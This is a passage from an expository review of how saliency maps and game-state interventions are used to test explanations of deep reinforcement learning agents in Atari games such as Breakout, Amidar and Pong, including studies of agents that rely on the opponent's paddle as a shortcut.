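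The researchers trained 50 A2C agents on each version. Agents whose second ball earned nothing had more saliency on the first ball, although the second still received some. Agents trained on the dual version had more saliency on the second ball. The profiles from the two versions separated almost completely (R = 0.97). Because the researchers set the rewards themselves and kept the screens nearly identical, this is good evidence that the rule change caused the change in the profiles.

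They also tested which ball the agents would play. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) describes the test, which uses 100 situations where both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. In the later study, 20 agents from each version took the test. They most often hit the ball with more saliency, and agents that got no reward for the second ball still sometimes hit it.

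The profile predicts the choice, but saliency may not cause it, because the reward could produce both. A stricter test would compare agents trained on the same version and check whether those with more saliency on the second ball also hit it more often.

The researchers interpret the remaining saliency on the unrewarded ball as a sign that the agents had not learned to ignore it. The agents may also have had trouble telling the balls apart. One ball is light grey and the other yellow, but the program converts each frame to greyscale before the agent receives it. With the usual conversion, their brightness values are 236 and about 226 out of 255. The similarity in brightness also weakens one of the study's controls. Agents trained with the two colours swapped kept the same preferences, but the swap hardly changed their input. The agents may have identified the first ball partly from the opponent's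 paddle, which always follows it.

Reward may have similar effects in other tasks. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) studied driving agents trained with either a complete or a minimal reward. In several scenarios, attention correlated positively with risk in one kind of agent and negatively in the other.

### A simulated arm that presses buttons

The same calculation works for inputs other than images. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. The agents receive camera images and proprioception (information about the arm, such as its joint angles). In one task, a screen shows a colour and the agent has four seconds to press the matching button.

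With the buttons in fixed positions, proprioception received more saliency than vision. An agent that has learned where the buttons are needs only the screen and the position of its arm, so it doesn't have to see the buttons. The researchers suspected that the agents had overfitted to this redundant information, so they trained ten new agents while randomly shifting the buttons by 10 centimetres and compared them with ten trained on fixed buttons. After 50 million steps, the agents trained with moving buttons had significantly more saliency on the buttons in the image (p = 0.009).

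The agents trained with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average, while those trained with moving buttons scored −4.5. The second group had barely learned the task, which may explain some of the difference in saliency. Relying on remembered positions is also sensible when the buttons don't move. To show that this reliance makes the agents fragile, the researchers would have to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones and measure how many presses they miss.

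In another task, the arm had to reach a joystick and use it to park a toy car. Saliency on proprioception rose while the agents were learning to reach the joystick, and vision became more important once the reward depended on parking the car. A profile taken only at the end of training would not have shown this sequence.

### Other map methods, object size and labels

Beylier and colleagues repeated their main measurements with gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps. Like the original method, all three gave the bricks a high share in DQN and QR-DQN agents and reproduced the preference for one ball or the other in the custom Pong games. The exact shares differed; for instance, SmoothGrad gave the bricks more weight in A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. For the simulated arm, they repeated only the button comparison and only with gradient maps. The difference was in the same direction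 as before but was not statistically significant.

The agreement is better evidence for comparisons between agents than for any particular percentage. In the custom Pong games, gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps all put more than 60 per cent of their saliency on the background, so a profile that includes only the named objects describes less than 40 per cent of each map.

The size of an object affects its share of the saliency even before training. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in custom Pong, the ball received much more saliency in an untrained network, so the increase could not have come from learning. With the larger ball, the paddles' share also fell during training, and the agents learned the game in about two million steps instead of three million. Comparing each final profile with the one from the same network before training would remove only some of the effect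 of size.

Changing the ball's speed is a cleaner test because the objects still look the same. With a faster ball, the agent's own paddle gained saliency and eventually had more than the opponent's. This makes sense if a faster ball leaves less room for error in positioning the paddle.

A profile, like an object saliency map, covers only the objects the researcher has listed. The list for Breakout contains the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score, but no tunnel, so these profiles cannot show whether the late rise in the bricks' share in DQN agents is related to digging a tunnel. A list of objects also cannot represent a relationship, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle. If an agent relies on that distance, both objects will get high shares, just as they would if it used their positions separately.

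The order of events during training is weak evidence of cause. In Breakout, saliency moved to the ball and paddle before the scores improved, but the same changes to the weights could have produced both. The link between the bricks' share of saliency and fragile play is also only a correlation, because changing the buffer changes everything the agent learns from. A more direct test would be to keep the buffer the same, train DQN agents on bricks that change colour from game to game, and check whether the bricks' share falls as the agents become more robust.

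## Testing a claim by changing the state of the game

Few researchers test the explanations they draw from saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, which came from 11 of the papers. Every claim assumed the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three claims were supported by any further experiment.

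Two of those three experiments changed the scene. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers placed an extra pellet beside the agent's usual route, and the agent did not eat it. In Space Invaders, they inverted a triangular formation of aliens, and the agent kept shooting from the far left as before and failed to clear it. In the third, another team suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, watched it play more games, and found that it died mainly of suffocation. Practice had changed little by late 2025, when Beylier and colleagues noted that studies typically produce saliency maps for a single agent in a few situations and interpret them by eye.

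Atrey and colleagues also object to the way researchers word their claims. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that their Seaquest agent had misunderstood a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove that wrong. A more specific claim would be that the agent shoots at divers and enemies about equally often from the same distance, which could be tested by counting the shots.

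### Writing a claim that can fail

To make claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed pattern:

*concepts X are salient ⟹ the agent has learned representation R, resulting in behaviour B*

The tunnelling explanation for Breakout is then that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball towards it.

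A saliency map can show that a feature X is salient, and a recording of play can show the behavior B. The learned representation R is harder to check because it is inside the network, but its consequences can be tested. An agent that has learned to identify tunnels should identify them wherever they are, so a researcher can move the tunnel and see how the agent responds.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

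A game's state is the set of facts from which it draws each screen, such as the position and speed of the ball, the score and the remaining bricks. Blurring the ball changes one frame but not the state, so the next frame shows the ball again. If the researcher moves the ball in the state, the game draws the new screen, and all later frames follow from the change. In Seaquest, the agent could not shoot the fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into the picture, but it could have shot one added to the state.

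Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change:

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Adding noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed | Teleporting the player |

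In research on causality, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that alters more than the researcher intended. Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Shifting the bricks in Breakout preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball, so the edit is a fair test of whether the agent recognises tunnels but a fat-handed test of whether it judges that distance.

The source code of the Atari games is not available, so researchers edit them in other ways. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders as programs that a researcher can pause, edit and resume. The copies are not exact, but agents trained on them performed about as well as agents trained on the originals. *HackAtari* (2024) keeps the original games and overwrites cells in the console's memory. It repeats this when necessary, because the game keeps writing its own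 values back. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrote more than 45 games so that researchers can edit the rules directly. In Kangaroo, for instance, they can move the ladders, whose positions are not stored in the console's memory.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox for three experiments, one in Breakout and two in Amidar. They trained their agents with A2C for 40 million steps and made gradient, blur and object maps.

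For Breakout, the researchers began with a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient and the paddle was on the right. They shifted the bricks sideways and expected the saliency to move with the tunnel. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. This alone was not evidence against the idea that the agent aims at tunnels, because a tunnel closer to the paddle may be easier to hit. The researchers therefore also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and mirrored the scene, first the bricks alone and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. The saliency around the tunnel was not mirrored in either case. They concluded that it depended heavily on the tunnel's location, and that the agent had not learned to aim at tunnels in general.

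The evidence is example maps, with no measurements over many frames. The experiment also used a new agent rather than the one Greydanus and colleagues had described as entering a "tunneling mode".

### Whether a trained agent should be symmetric

The Breakout experiment assumes that an agent that understands tunnels would treat left and right alike. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define when a task itself is symmetric. Let L mirror a situation and K swap the actions "left" and "right". The task is symmetric if, for every situation s, action a and next situation s′,

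R(s, a) = R(L[s], K[a])

T(s′ | s, a) = T(L[s′] | L[s], K[a])

where R is the reward and T is the probability of reaching s′. The highest achievable Q-values are then the same in a situation and its mirror image, once left and right are swapped:

Q\*(s, a) = Q\*(L[s], K[a])

Breakout comes close to meeting these conditions if the researcher mirrors everything, including the ball's direction. Shifting the bricks does not, because it changes where they are relative to the ball and the side walls. The optimal Q-values may change as a result, and even a perfect player's map may change. The full mirror image is the only edit in this experiment with a clear theoretical prediction.

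That prediction is about the best possible values, which a trained network only approximates. If an agent has nearly always dug on the left, it has had little training on tunnels on the right. Van der Pol and colleagues point out that deep reinforcement learning does not usually exploit such symmetries. They therefore built reflection into the weights of their networks, which learned Pong faster than ordinary ones.

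The training algorithm also matters. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained a DQN network and a PPO network on a maze. The networks were identical up to their output layers, and both solved the task. The DQN network represented equivalent places similarly, while the PPO network grouped places that called for the same action. They found the same broad pattern for mirrored situations in Pong. A2C is a policy-gradient method like PPO, so an A2C agent may play well and still represent a left tunnel and a right tunnel quite differently. This is an extrapolation, since similar internal activity is not the same as similar saliency, but it makes the lopsided Breakout maps less surprising.

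The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel, but the agent may still exploit the particular tunnel it usually digs.

Tosch and colleagues tested the behaviour directly on a PPO agent. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit, and measured how long the agent took to finish it. The agent was very quick in one central column, a bit slower in the column to its left and on some bricks at the upper left, and took about equally long on all the others. They also saw it send the ball to predictable places whatever the board looked like. This is better evidence against deliberate aiming than the maps are, though it too comes from a single agent.

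### Changing the score in Amidar

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player earns points by walking along every segment of a grid while avoiding five enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player. They suspected that the agent used the score to guide its route, which could work because the game is deterministic, so the score shows how far the agent has got.

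They changed the displayed score in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. At each step they measured the reward so far and the average saliency in a 25 × 15 pixel box around the score. Reward fell by different amounts under the four manipulations, usually because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in normal play. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both relative to normal play.

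| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues write that the correlations for object maps were insignificant for all but one manipulation, but in their own figures only one, for the fixed score, was insignificant (p = 0.20). This hardly affects their argument, because even the largest correlation, 0.286, accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation. They also calculated the p-values as if 1,000 consecutive steps were independent, which they are not. When an agent died early, they set its saliency to zero and kept its reward constant for the remaining steps, which could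 produce some correlation by itself.

They conclude that the agent's behaviour is "underdetermined by salience", meaning that the same map is compatible with very different play. This is correct, but it doesn't make the map wrong. The map marked the score as important, and changing the score did damage the agent's play. An agent that reads the score at every step should be sensitive to it whether the number is right or wrong, so we would expect steady saliency. The map could not show how the agent used the score or how much harm a false one would do.

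It is also uncertain whether the agent uses the score at all, because Amidar agents can fail after almost any unfamiliar change. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) marked a single segment of the grid as already walked at the start of a game. This brought a trained DQN agent closer to finishing the level, yet its reward fell to about a tenth of normal. In wider tests with one to four segments filled in, the agent mostly stood still. The altered boards were not unusually hard, since an agent trained on them earned 77 per cent of the normal reward. A score of 3,000 at the start of a game may disrupt an agent's play in the same way. The experiment needed a control that changed another part of the screen by a similar amount, as Beylier and colleagues did when they recoloured the bricks in Breakout.

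### Moving the enemies in Amidar

Atrey and colleagues had the impression from the maps that enemies lit up as they approached the player. The corresponding claim is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them.

They first measured each enemy's saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured their saliency again. A negative correlation means that closer enemies were more salient.

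| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur maps, ordinary play | Blur maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The −0.298 is probably a misprint for −0.030, which would fit its reported p-value of 0.35.)

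The researchers report no correlation even in ordinary play and treat their first impression as an example of how easily people see patterns that are not there. But the impression had some basis in the blur maps, where all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer.

When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship almost disappeared. Only enemy 1 in the blur maps still showed a weak effect in the expected direction (p = 0.01). Observation alone can mislead here because, in a deterministic game, an enemy may always come close at the same few moments, and something else about those moments may make the network sensitive to it.

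The null result comes from few measurements, only about 100 to 150 for each of enemies 2 to 5, judging by the published correlations and p-values. A sample that small would miss a true correlation of 0.2 for any one enemy more than a third of the time. For the gradient maps, the slopes and correlations after moving the enemies are all exactly zero, which suggests that the measured saliency never varied, perhaps because of a measurement fault.

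The enemies' movement is another problem. Tosch and colleagues found that Amidar's enemies seem to follow fixed loops. Toybox reproduces these loops with a table of positions, so if a researcher moves an enemy, it jumps back to its route at the next step. The experiment can therefore show how one saliency map changes, but not whether the agent would run away from the moved enemy.

To test avoidance, Tosch and colleagues replaced the table with other rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight. They also started the enemies close to the player. An A2C agent did surprisingly well at first, but only by using up its jumps, which let the player pass enemies. Without jumps, it died quickly under every rule except the table it had trained on. The researchers suggest that agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. That is plausible, although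 a human player surrounded by enemies and unable to jump might also die quickly.

### Exploratory or explanatory

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an "exploratory tool" and not an explanatory one. Researchers can use a map to decide what to investigate, but not to establish why the agent behaves as it does.

This is a sound rule for practice, and the survey is the best argument for it. Of the 46 claims, 43 were not tested further, so nobody knows how many are true. The three experiments are weaker support. They cover two games and one training algorithm, and the researchers call their choice of model arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method. The experiments show that a natural reading of a map can be wrong, but not how often this happens or whether DQN agents' maps are more reliable. A single trained agent can also be unusual. Tosch and colleagues used an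 algorithm called ACKTR to train ten Breakout agents that differed only in their random seed, and one of them averaged below 2 points in every test.

The experiments also measure saliency more thoroughly than behaviour, although the claims are meant to explain behaviour. The Breakout and enemy experiments check whether saliency follows a concept, but neither records whether the agent hits the moved tunnel or avoids the moved enemy. The Toybox study did measure behaviour in Space Invaders, where Greydanus and colleagues had suspected that their agent was checking for cover. When Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields, their agent spent its time in the same places as before. They tested a different agent, but the result is a reason to doubt that such agents seek cover.

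### A procedure for testing a claim

The tunnel claim can serve as an example.

1. Write the claim in three parts. The unfinished tunnel is salient, so the agent has learned to identify unfinished tunnels, which results in it hitting the ball towards them.
2. Name the result that would refute it before running anything. Here, the claim fails if the agent hits a column no more often when it contains an unfinished tunnel than when the wall is complete.
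3. Choose an intervention that changes one thing. Remove all but one brick from a column and leave the ball, the paddle and their speeds alone. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some changes alter the goal of the game, its difficulty or the best way to play it, which makes a drop in score ambiguous.
4. Choose a control of the same size. Remove equally many bricks from along the bottom row, so that the wall looks just as damaged but has no tunnel.
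5. Save the game at many moments and continue each one in three copies: original, altered and control. If the agent receives several frames at once, wait until the old ones have passed out of its input before measuring anything.
6. Measure saliency and behaviour separately, and repeat the test with several agents trained from different random seeds.

If a test measures the agent's score, it also needs a check on whether the altered game is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues had people practise 15 Atari games and then play an altered version of each. People improved on 13 of the altered games, so greater difficulty does not explain why most agents' scores collapsed on the same versions. Difficulty can also be checked with less effort by training a new agent on the altered game, as Witty and colleagues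 did.

Step 5 uses many saved moments because an object's importance depends on what the agent is doing at the time. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) gives an example from a physics puzzle with a catapult. In one run, the solution bounced a ball off a deflector, so removing the deflector caused failure while shrinking another ball did not. In a second run, the solution launched the ball directly, and the effects were reversed. Testing a single moment could have led to either conclusion, and averaging over both runs would have hidden the difference.

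Suppose the agent sends 10 per cent of its shots into a given column when the wall is complete, 30 per cent when the column holds an unfinished tunnel, and 11 per cent in the control. The behavioural part of the claim has then survived. If the control also gives 30 per cent, the agent is reacting to missing bricks in general. With the saliency measurements alongside, there are four possible outcomes:

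| | Agent hits the tunnel more often | Agent's aim does not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Saliency follows the tunnel** | The claim survives | The tunnel affects the network's output, but not where the agent aims |
| **Saliency does not follow the tunnel** | The agent responds to tunnels, but the map does not show it | The claim fails |

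## Removing or altering the opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested well-trained Pong agents by making the opponent's paddle invisible while the opponent kept hitting the ball. The agents normally won most of their points, but their scores fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps of well-trained Pong agents often mark the ball and both paddles, as they did for these agents. A viewer of such a map will probably conclude that the agent watches the ball to return it and the opponent to decide where to aim.

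The agents could not return the ball. If they had needed the opponent only for aiming, they should still have returned it, perhaps with weaker shots. Delfosse and colleagues concluded that the agents had been using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. The paddle was a shortcut, a cue that goes with success in training but fails when the environment changes.

### The opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball

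The built-in opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6 per cent.

An agent could use the opponent's paddle to predict the ball's height. If two quantities have a correlation of r, predicting one from the other leaves an error of √(1 − r²) times the original spread, and this factor is about 0.09 here. The agent's paddle can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, its height has a standard deviation of 45 pixels, so a prediction from the opponent's paddle is typically off by only 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it would usually meet the ball.

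The correlation may be lower when a skilled agent plays, because it wins points with shots that the opponent fails to reach. But at those moments the ball is moving away from the agent, so misjudging the ball's height does not hurt its play. The paddle may also be easier for a network to detect than the ball, which is small and sometimes flickers.

### Finding the shortcut in a decision tree

The researchers found the shortcut with a type of agent that they call a SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottlenecks Agent), whose decisions people can read. It works in four steps:

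1. It receives a list of the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour. In these experiments, software supplied the list directly, so the agent did not have to learn to recognise objects.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these numbers.
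4. After training, an algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree chose "right" because the nearest flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In Pong, the choice depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. A heat map would have marked both paddles without showing that the distance between them mattered.

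The tree suggested that the agent was ignoring the ball, at least to some degree, so the researchers examined how the opponent moves and then hid the opponent. The readable agent failed in the same way as a PPO agent that plays from pixels, and they report the same result for a DQN agent. The tree explains only the readable agent, so the idea that the pixel agents use the same shortcut is an inference from their similar failure.

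No problem was apparent from the scores in ordinary Pong. Over 60 games, the pixel-based PPO agents averaged 16.4 points, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. Delfosse and colleagues show the scores with the hidden opponent only in a chart, without exact figures.

### Deleting the opponent from the agent's inputs

A readable agent is also easy to correct. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained a new agent on the rest. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In ordinary Pong, it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for the readable agent that still had the opponent in its inputs, so the correction did not lower the score.

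The new agent could hardly have failed the test, since its input never included the opponent and hiding it changed nothing. The agent's win is more informative, because it indicates that the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough information to beat this opponent. The game with the hidden opponent is therefore not too hard. The correction also removed some other inputs, such as colours, but these are unlikely to matter in Pong.

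Another remedy keeps the opponent in the inputs and changes the reward. A random player takes about 2,230 steps on average to score its first point, so an untrained agent gets little guidance about what to watch. Delfosse and colleagues added a penalty that grows with the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. Winning shots became 2.7 times as frequent for a beginner, and they observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. This suggests that the shortcut comes partly from the sparse reward.

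Delfosse and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on the faithfulness of saliency maps and, more importantly, on their level of detail. The second criticism is stronger, because the maps correctly marked the opponent as important. Hiding the opponent ruined the agents' play, but it was a mistake to assume that the opponent mattered for aiming.

They also describe the problem as "goal misalignment" and compare it with the platform game CoinRun, where agents trained on levels with a coin at the far end still ran to the end after researchers moved the coin. The comparison is loose, because the CoinRun agents had learned to reach the wrong target, while the Pong agents may have learned the right goal, returning the ball, and only lost the cue they used to do it.

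### Freezing the opponent instead of hiding it

Blüml and colleagues tested the same shortcut without removing anything from the screen. Their program reads the ball's horizontal speed from the console's memory and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, keeps overwriting the opponent's vertical position with its previous value. The opponent returns the ball, stands still until the agent hits it back, and then moves normally again. As a result, the opponent's position no longer shows where the ball is when the agent needs to return it.

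The researchers measure the change in performance relative to random play:

change = [(altered score − random score in altered game) − (normal score − random score in normal game)] / |normal score − random score in normal game|

Random play earns −20.6 in both versions of Pong. DQN scores 19 normally and −15 against the frozen opponent, so its lead over random play falls from 39.6 to 5.6 points, a change of −86 per cent. The last column of the table gives this percentage change, calculated from the published scores. MDQN, i-DQN and C51 are variants of DQN, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method that trains on many copies of the game at once.

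| Player | Normal Pong | Frozen opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six standard algorithms produced agents that lost heavily. The sixth, IMPALA, had a small drop that is within the statistical uncertainty. The agents with object masks, which receive the screen without its background, also kept most of their lead, although they too could see the opponent. The shortcut is therefore common in Pong but not inevitable. It is unclear what prevents it. The mask agents trained for 40 million frames instead of 200 million, so they may have had less time to overfit. IMPALA has a larger network, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the PPO agents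 shared that design.

The collapsed agents still did somewhat better than random play, but this is not evidence that they tracked the ball. An agent that only copied the frozen paddle would wait at the height where the opponent last hit the ball, so it would return any shot that travelled nearly level.

### What each test leaves open

Hiding the opponent creates an image the agent never saw in training, which may disrupt the network even if the agent normally tracks the ball directly. A useful control would hide something of the same size that should not matter, such as part of the score display. If the agent still played normally, the collapse would more likely be specific to hiding the opponent.

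Freezing the opponent avoids the problem of a missing object, but it creates combinations of positions that the agent rarely saw during training, such as the ball approaching near the top of the screen while the opponent stands near the bottom. A network that mainly tracks the ball could still respond badly to such a frame. Freezing also changes how the game continues, because the opponent starts its next move from a different position.

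The two tests have different weaknesses, so they are more convincing together than either is alone. The comparison would be stronger if the two teams had tested the same agents.

A sharper test would draw the opponent's paddle at the wrong height and leave its real position unchanged. Suppose the agent moves to a height that is a weighted average of the opponent's height p and the ball's height b:

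target = w × p + (1 − w) × b

Suppose the agent moves its paddle toward a target height that depends on the opponent's height with weight w. Drawing the opponent 20 pixels too high then raises the target by 20w pixels, so if the paddle ends up 10 pixels too high on average, w is 0.5. If the altered picture only disrupts the network's processing, the paddle's errors should not vary with the direction and size of the shift. The test therefore measures how much the agent relies on the opponent, which the game score cannot measure.

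By the same formula, even a small dependence on the opponent can ruin an agent's play. The centre of a 16-pixel paddle can be about 8 pixels off before the ball gets past. If the frozen opponent is 60 pixels above or below the ball, the agent misses whenever w exceeds 8/60, or about 0.13. An agent that relies on the ball for 80 per cent of its estimate would miss almost as many of these shots as one that ignores the ball. A fall to random-level play therefore does not show that the agent had learned nothing about the ball.

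### Other Pong agents and other opponents

Greydanus and colleagues found that their Pong agent's maps mainly showed its own paddle as the ball approached, and suspected that it had memorised a routine against this opponent. An agent can thus overfit to an opponent in at least two ways, by memorising how to beat it or by using the opponent's paddle to find the ball. Altering the game can distinguish these from tracking the ball itself.

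| How the agent positions its paddle | Opponent hidden | Opponent frozen | Ball suddenly deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| It tracks the ball | Plays on | Plays on | Adjusts |
| It tracks the opponent's paddle | Fails | Returns only fairly level shots | Adjusts as the opponent follows the ball |
| It repeats a memorised routine | Plays on | Fails once the opponent's shots change | Misses |

The predictions for the routine assume a deterministic game. Hiding the opponent would not affect an agent that relies on a routine, because the ball would take the same path. An agent could therefore pass the hidden-opponent test and still be badly overfitted. Real agents may also combine these methods, for example by using a routine for the winning shot and the opponent's paddle for everything else.

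Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, encountered the same problem while building an exhibit in which visitors could play Pong against an agent. They wrote their own version with two computer opponents. One always tracked the ball, like the Atari opponent. The other tracked the ball only when it was approaching and moved up or down at random when the ball was heading towards the agent.

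Agents trained against the constant tracker often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. Against the other opponent or a person, they did no better than random play. Neuwirth and Riley suggested that the agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position. The random movements remove that information just when the agent needs it, much as freezing the opponent does. Unlike in the hidden-opponent test, the opponent stays visible and keeps moving.

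The training results support the same explanation. An agent trained from the start against the partly random opponent never scored more than 15 points, even after 10,000 rounds. The agent probably did poorly because it lacked a helpful cue, even though this opponent should be easier to beat, since it wanders out of position during every rally.

Neuwirth and Riley then enlarged the ball from 2 to 6 pixels, reasoning that a more visible ball could replace the missing cue. The agent trained with the large ball outperformed all their other agents and could compete with people. This fits the idea that agents rely on the opponent when the ball is hard to see, although a larger ball may also be easier to hit. Drawing the ball larger without changing its collision size could separate the two explanations.

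Training against a variety of opponents is another possible remedy. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) trained a standard DQN agent against the Atari opponent for 45 million steps and trained other agents against earlier versions of themselves. In one scheme, the agent faced a randomly chosen one of its five most recent saved versions. In the other, it faced only its immediate predecessor and moved on once it was winning by more than 15 points on average. The most experienced agents from the two schemes beat the standard agent by an average of 20.4 and 20 points, after much less training.

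The researchers also froze the standard agent and trained new opponents to beat it. The new opponents reached a score of 21 within about a million steps, while the later self-play agents were much harder to beat. This is good evidence that success against the Atari opponent does not carry over to others, but it does not identify the cause. A new opponent plays different shots and also moves its paddle differently, and either change could defeat the standard agent.

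He and colleagues found that the self-play agents' internal activity predicted where the ball would land more accurately than the standard agent's did. Even the standard agent's activity explained 41 per cent of the variation in landing position. This does not prove that the standard agent tracked the ball, because its network could have obtained some of this information from the opponent's paddle.

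### Altered versions of 17 games

The frozen opponent is one of 32 changes across 17 games that Blüml and colleagues used to compare algorithms. They chose the changes from HackAtari, their collection of more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of the 32 were meant to make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. They tested the six algorithms in the Pong table and several kinds of object-based agent, playing 30 episodes of each version. They report the average of the middle half of the scores, so a few extreme games have little influence.

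Every type of agent did worse overall on the altered games. The researchers then compared the agents with people on 15 games, with one change in each. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, still lost more than half its performance on 10 of them.

The published scores confirm nine of IMPALA's ten large drops. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a drop only because the score for random play rose more, from 63 to 90. Random play beat IMPALA in both versions, so the percentage for this game is weak evidence about robustness.

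Object-based agents coped better, especially with changes of colour. When the player's boxer turned red, the ordinary PPO agent fell from 99 points to −1, while a PPO agent that received simple masks of the objects stayed at 96. SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. But all the object-based agents did much worse after most changes to the rules or movements. A list of objects removes irrelevant visual details, but the agent can still learn the wrong relation between the objects, as the SCoBot did in Pong.

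Agents' scores fall even when a game becomes easier, which shows that they generalise poorly. Blüml and colleagues conclude from these falls that agents consistently learn shortcuts, but this is too broad, because a shortcut is only one possible reason. In Space Invaders, for instance, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut the DQN agent's score from 4,173 to 475. The agent may have used the shields' exact position as a cue, or the network may just be fragile. The PPO agent's score fell only from 1,406 to 1,158 after the same change.

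### How people coped with the same changes

The body of the paper gives the number of human participants as both 128 and 134. The appendix explains only the first figure. Of the 160 people who completed the study, the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing, had technical problems or had not finished every phase, which left 128. With either figure, each game had only about eight or nine players.

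Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. Their average score fell in only two games, slightly in Bank Heist (from 269 to 242) and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man (from 997 to 674). In the altered Bank Heist, where two police cars replaced two of the banks, every standard agent tested scored zero.

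The study shows that most of the altered games are manageable for people, but it exaggerates the contrast with agents in three ways. Everyone played the altered game last, so some of the improvement may come from practice, which could have been measured by having another group play the original game twice. People could also keep learning during the 15 minutes, while the agents' weights were fixed. Finally, example instructions for Freeway, a road-crossing game, state that all the cars have stopped, so some participants may have known about the change in advance.

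In Pong, the human players' scores also had little room to fall. They averaged −15.2 in the normal game, close to the minimum of −21, while most of the agents began near the maximum of +21. After the change, people scored −12.2 and the DQN agent −15. The percentage changes, +55 for people and −86 for the DQN agent, make the difference look very large, but the final scores are only about three points apart. The result supports the claim that freezing the opponent does not make Pong harder, but it is weak evidence about how skilled human players would respond.

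### What a fall in score can mean

An agent's score can also fall because the change removed its source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captured baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys scores more points, and Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and do that. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, PPO's score dropped from 13,525 points to zero, while people improved from 460 to 2,431. The agent had learned a high-scoring strategy that no longer worked, which is a different failure from misjudging where something is.

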